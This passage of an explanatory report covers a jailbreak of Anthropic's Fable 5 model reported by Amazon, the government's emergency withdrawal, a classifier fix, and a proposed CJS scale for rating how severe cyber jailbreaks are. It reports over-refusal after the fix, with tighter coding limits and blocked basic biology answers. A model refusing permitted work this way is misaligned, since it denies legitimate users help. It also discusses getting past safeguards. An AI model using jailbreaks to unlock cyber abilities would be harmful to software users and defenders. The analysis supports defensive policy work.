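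In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the decision, and that Kessler said the rules did not require them to. Asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

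According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the updated safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless officials thought even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

Neither Amazon's report nor the government's risk evaluation appears to be public. The export control letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic, a reviewer Anthropic chose, and officials who mostly spoke anonymously.

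### Whether withdrawal was proportionate

Anthropic argued that developers could hardly release anything if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. Other test results support this. Every system in AISI's 2025 report and in GAO's covert tests eventually failed, so no developer could meet a standard of zero bypasses.

But the administration wasn't proposing that standard for every model. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. The distinction is reasonable, since a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model can matter more than a large gap in a weak model's. But it justifies withdrawal only if the gap gives access to the abilities that make the model special, and neither side has published evidence that would show whether it does.

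On the public evidence, the response looks disproportionate. Anthropic named the weaker models that reproduced the results, while officials gave no example of something dangerous that only the jailbroken Fable 5 could do. Outside tests by AISI and FAR.AI also gave no sign that Fable 5's safeguards were unusually easy to bypass. Classified evidence could change this judgement, but the government would have to describe at least some of it before outsiders could give it much weight.

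How the report reached officials may also affect future testing. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before telling others. Kahn says it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A company that expects an immediate shutdown has less reason to invite outsiders to look for weaknesses.

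### One technique blocked in over 99% of cases

When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Four days later, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

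Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so someone who tried the technique on the code in Amazon's report might still get what they wanted. The fix matters more if the technique would also have worked on targets that only Fable 5 could handle. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, the fix probably prevents very little harm.

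Anthropic doesn't say how many tests the 99% is based on or what it counted as a case. By the rule of three, a tester who saw no failures would need about 300 tests to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%.

More importantly, the figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would stop an attacker who studied the fix and changed approach. Anthropic's 2025 trial of rapid fixes tested this better, because it used attacks new to the classifier. AISI's specialists found new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after each round of fixes.

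Anthropic says that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate would interrupt another 1,000 of every million harmless requests. To judge whether the classifier is worth these interruptions, one would also need to know how many of the attackers it stops could not use another model instead.

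Some users complained within days of the return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes reports of tighter limits on coding and of blocked answers to basic biology questions. The new cybersecurity classifier probably doesn't explain the biology complaints. Anthropic said it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests over the following weeks.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight and foreign models. The switch to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm to defenders, since flagged users still get an answer from a capable model. But defenders working on a bug that is too difficult for Opus 4.8 still lose the help they need.

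### Four criteria for severity

The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. It rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

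The rating depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models. Output that speeds up experts scores high. If an expert has to sort good answers from bad ones, the score falls.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
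- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and so does one that is almost as easy to find. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

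Adding the four scores gives a provisional level, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

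The capability gain from a jailbreak changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have given attackers a large advantage. The same output today would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

### Scoring the Amazon case

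The ratings below are an illustration, based on the two conflicting accounts of Amazon's report.

| Criterion | If Anthropic and Moussouris are right | If the officials quoted by Fox Business are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker models produced the same results | High, because the bypass opened Mythos's full cyber abilities |
| Breadth | Low, because it allowed one kind of security work on several vulnerabilities | High, because it worked across many kinds of attack |
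| Ease of weaponisation | Medium, because the technique was simple but using the output took several manual steps | Unclear, because officials gave no details |
| Discoverability | High, because the technique was easy to find | High, especially if several companies found it |
| Overall level | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

The case could therefore fall at either end of the scale, depending on capability gain. The framework shows what evidence would resolve the disagreement. Testers could apply the technique to a set of difficult vulnerabilities, give weaker models the same tasks, and publish how many each model solved.

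The score in the public row also changed quickly. On 11 June, only Amazon and the people it had told may have known the technique. Within four days the press had described it, so even a technique that was hard to discover would have scored full marks by then.

A powerful jailbreak can be underrated if scoring stops at zero capability gain. If researchers try it only on easy problems, weaker models will match the results, and scoring will end before anyone considers breadth. The people who score a jailbreak should test it on hard problems first. Preferably, at least some of them should be independent of the developer, which may lose sales if it rates a jailbreak of its own product as severe.

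Adding the scores can also mislead. A public technique that is easy to use and works widely could get a fairly high total even if it gives attackers only slightly more than they already had. A secret technique that gives experts major help with one kind of attack might get a lower total. Reviewers can correct the secret technique's rating by raising it, but the rules don't let them lower the public technique's rating.

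### The framework and the bounty programme by December

Security teams use a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate flaws in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considered what the AI field could learn from two decades of such scoring. Unlike a software flaw's rating, a jailbreak's rating can fall without any repair because other models improve. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, so a rating from July could be too high by December. Each score should include its date and the models used for comparison.

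The Frontier Model Forum's proposal for grading jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported on 10 November, uses criteria very similar to Anthropic's. An industry body is better placed than one company to get competitors to use the same scale. But the system was still a proposal, and no government appears to have committed to using it when deciding whether to restrict a model.

Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps could prevent a repeat of the Friday afternoon phone dispute, but they still depend on both sides agreeing about how severe a jailbreak is.

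Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It gives researchers a direct way to report narrow findings like Amazon's, which would not fit well in Anthropic's separate standing bounty for universal jailbreaks. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how it scored them or how long the fixes took. Publishing this information, with a few scored examples that an outside body had checked, would show whether the company fairly rates jailbreaks of its own models.
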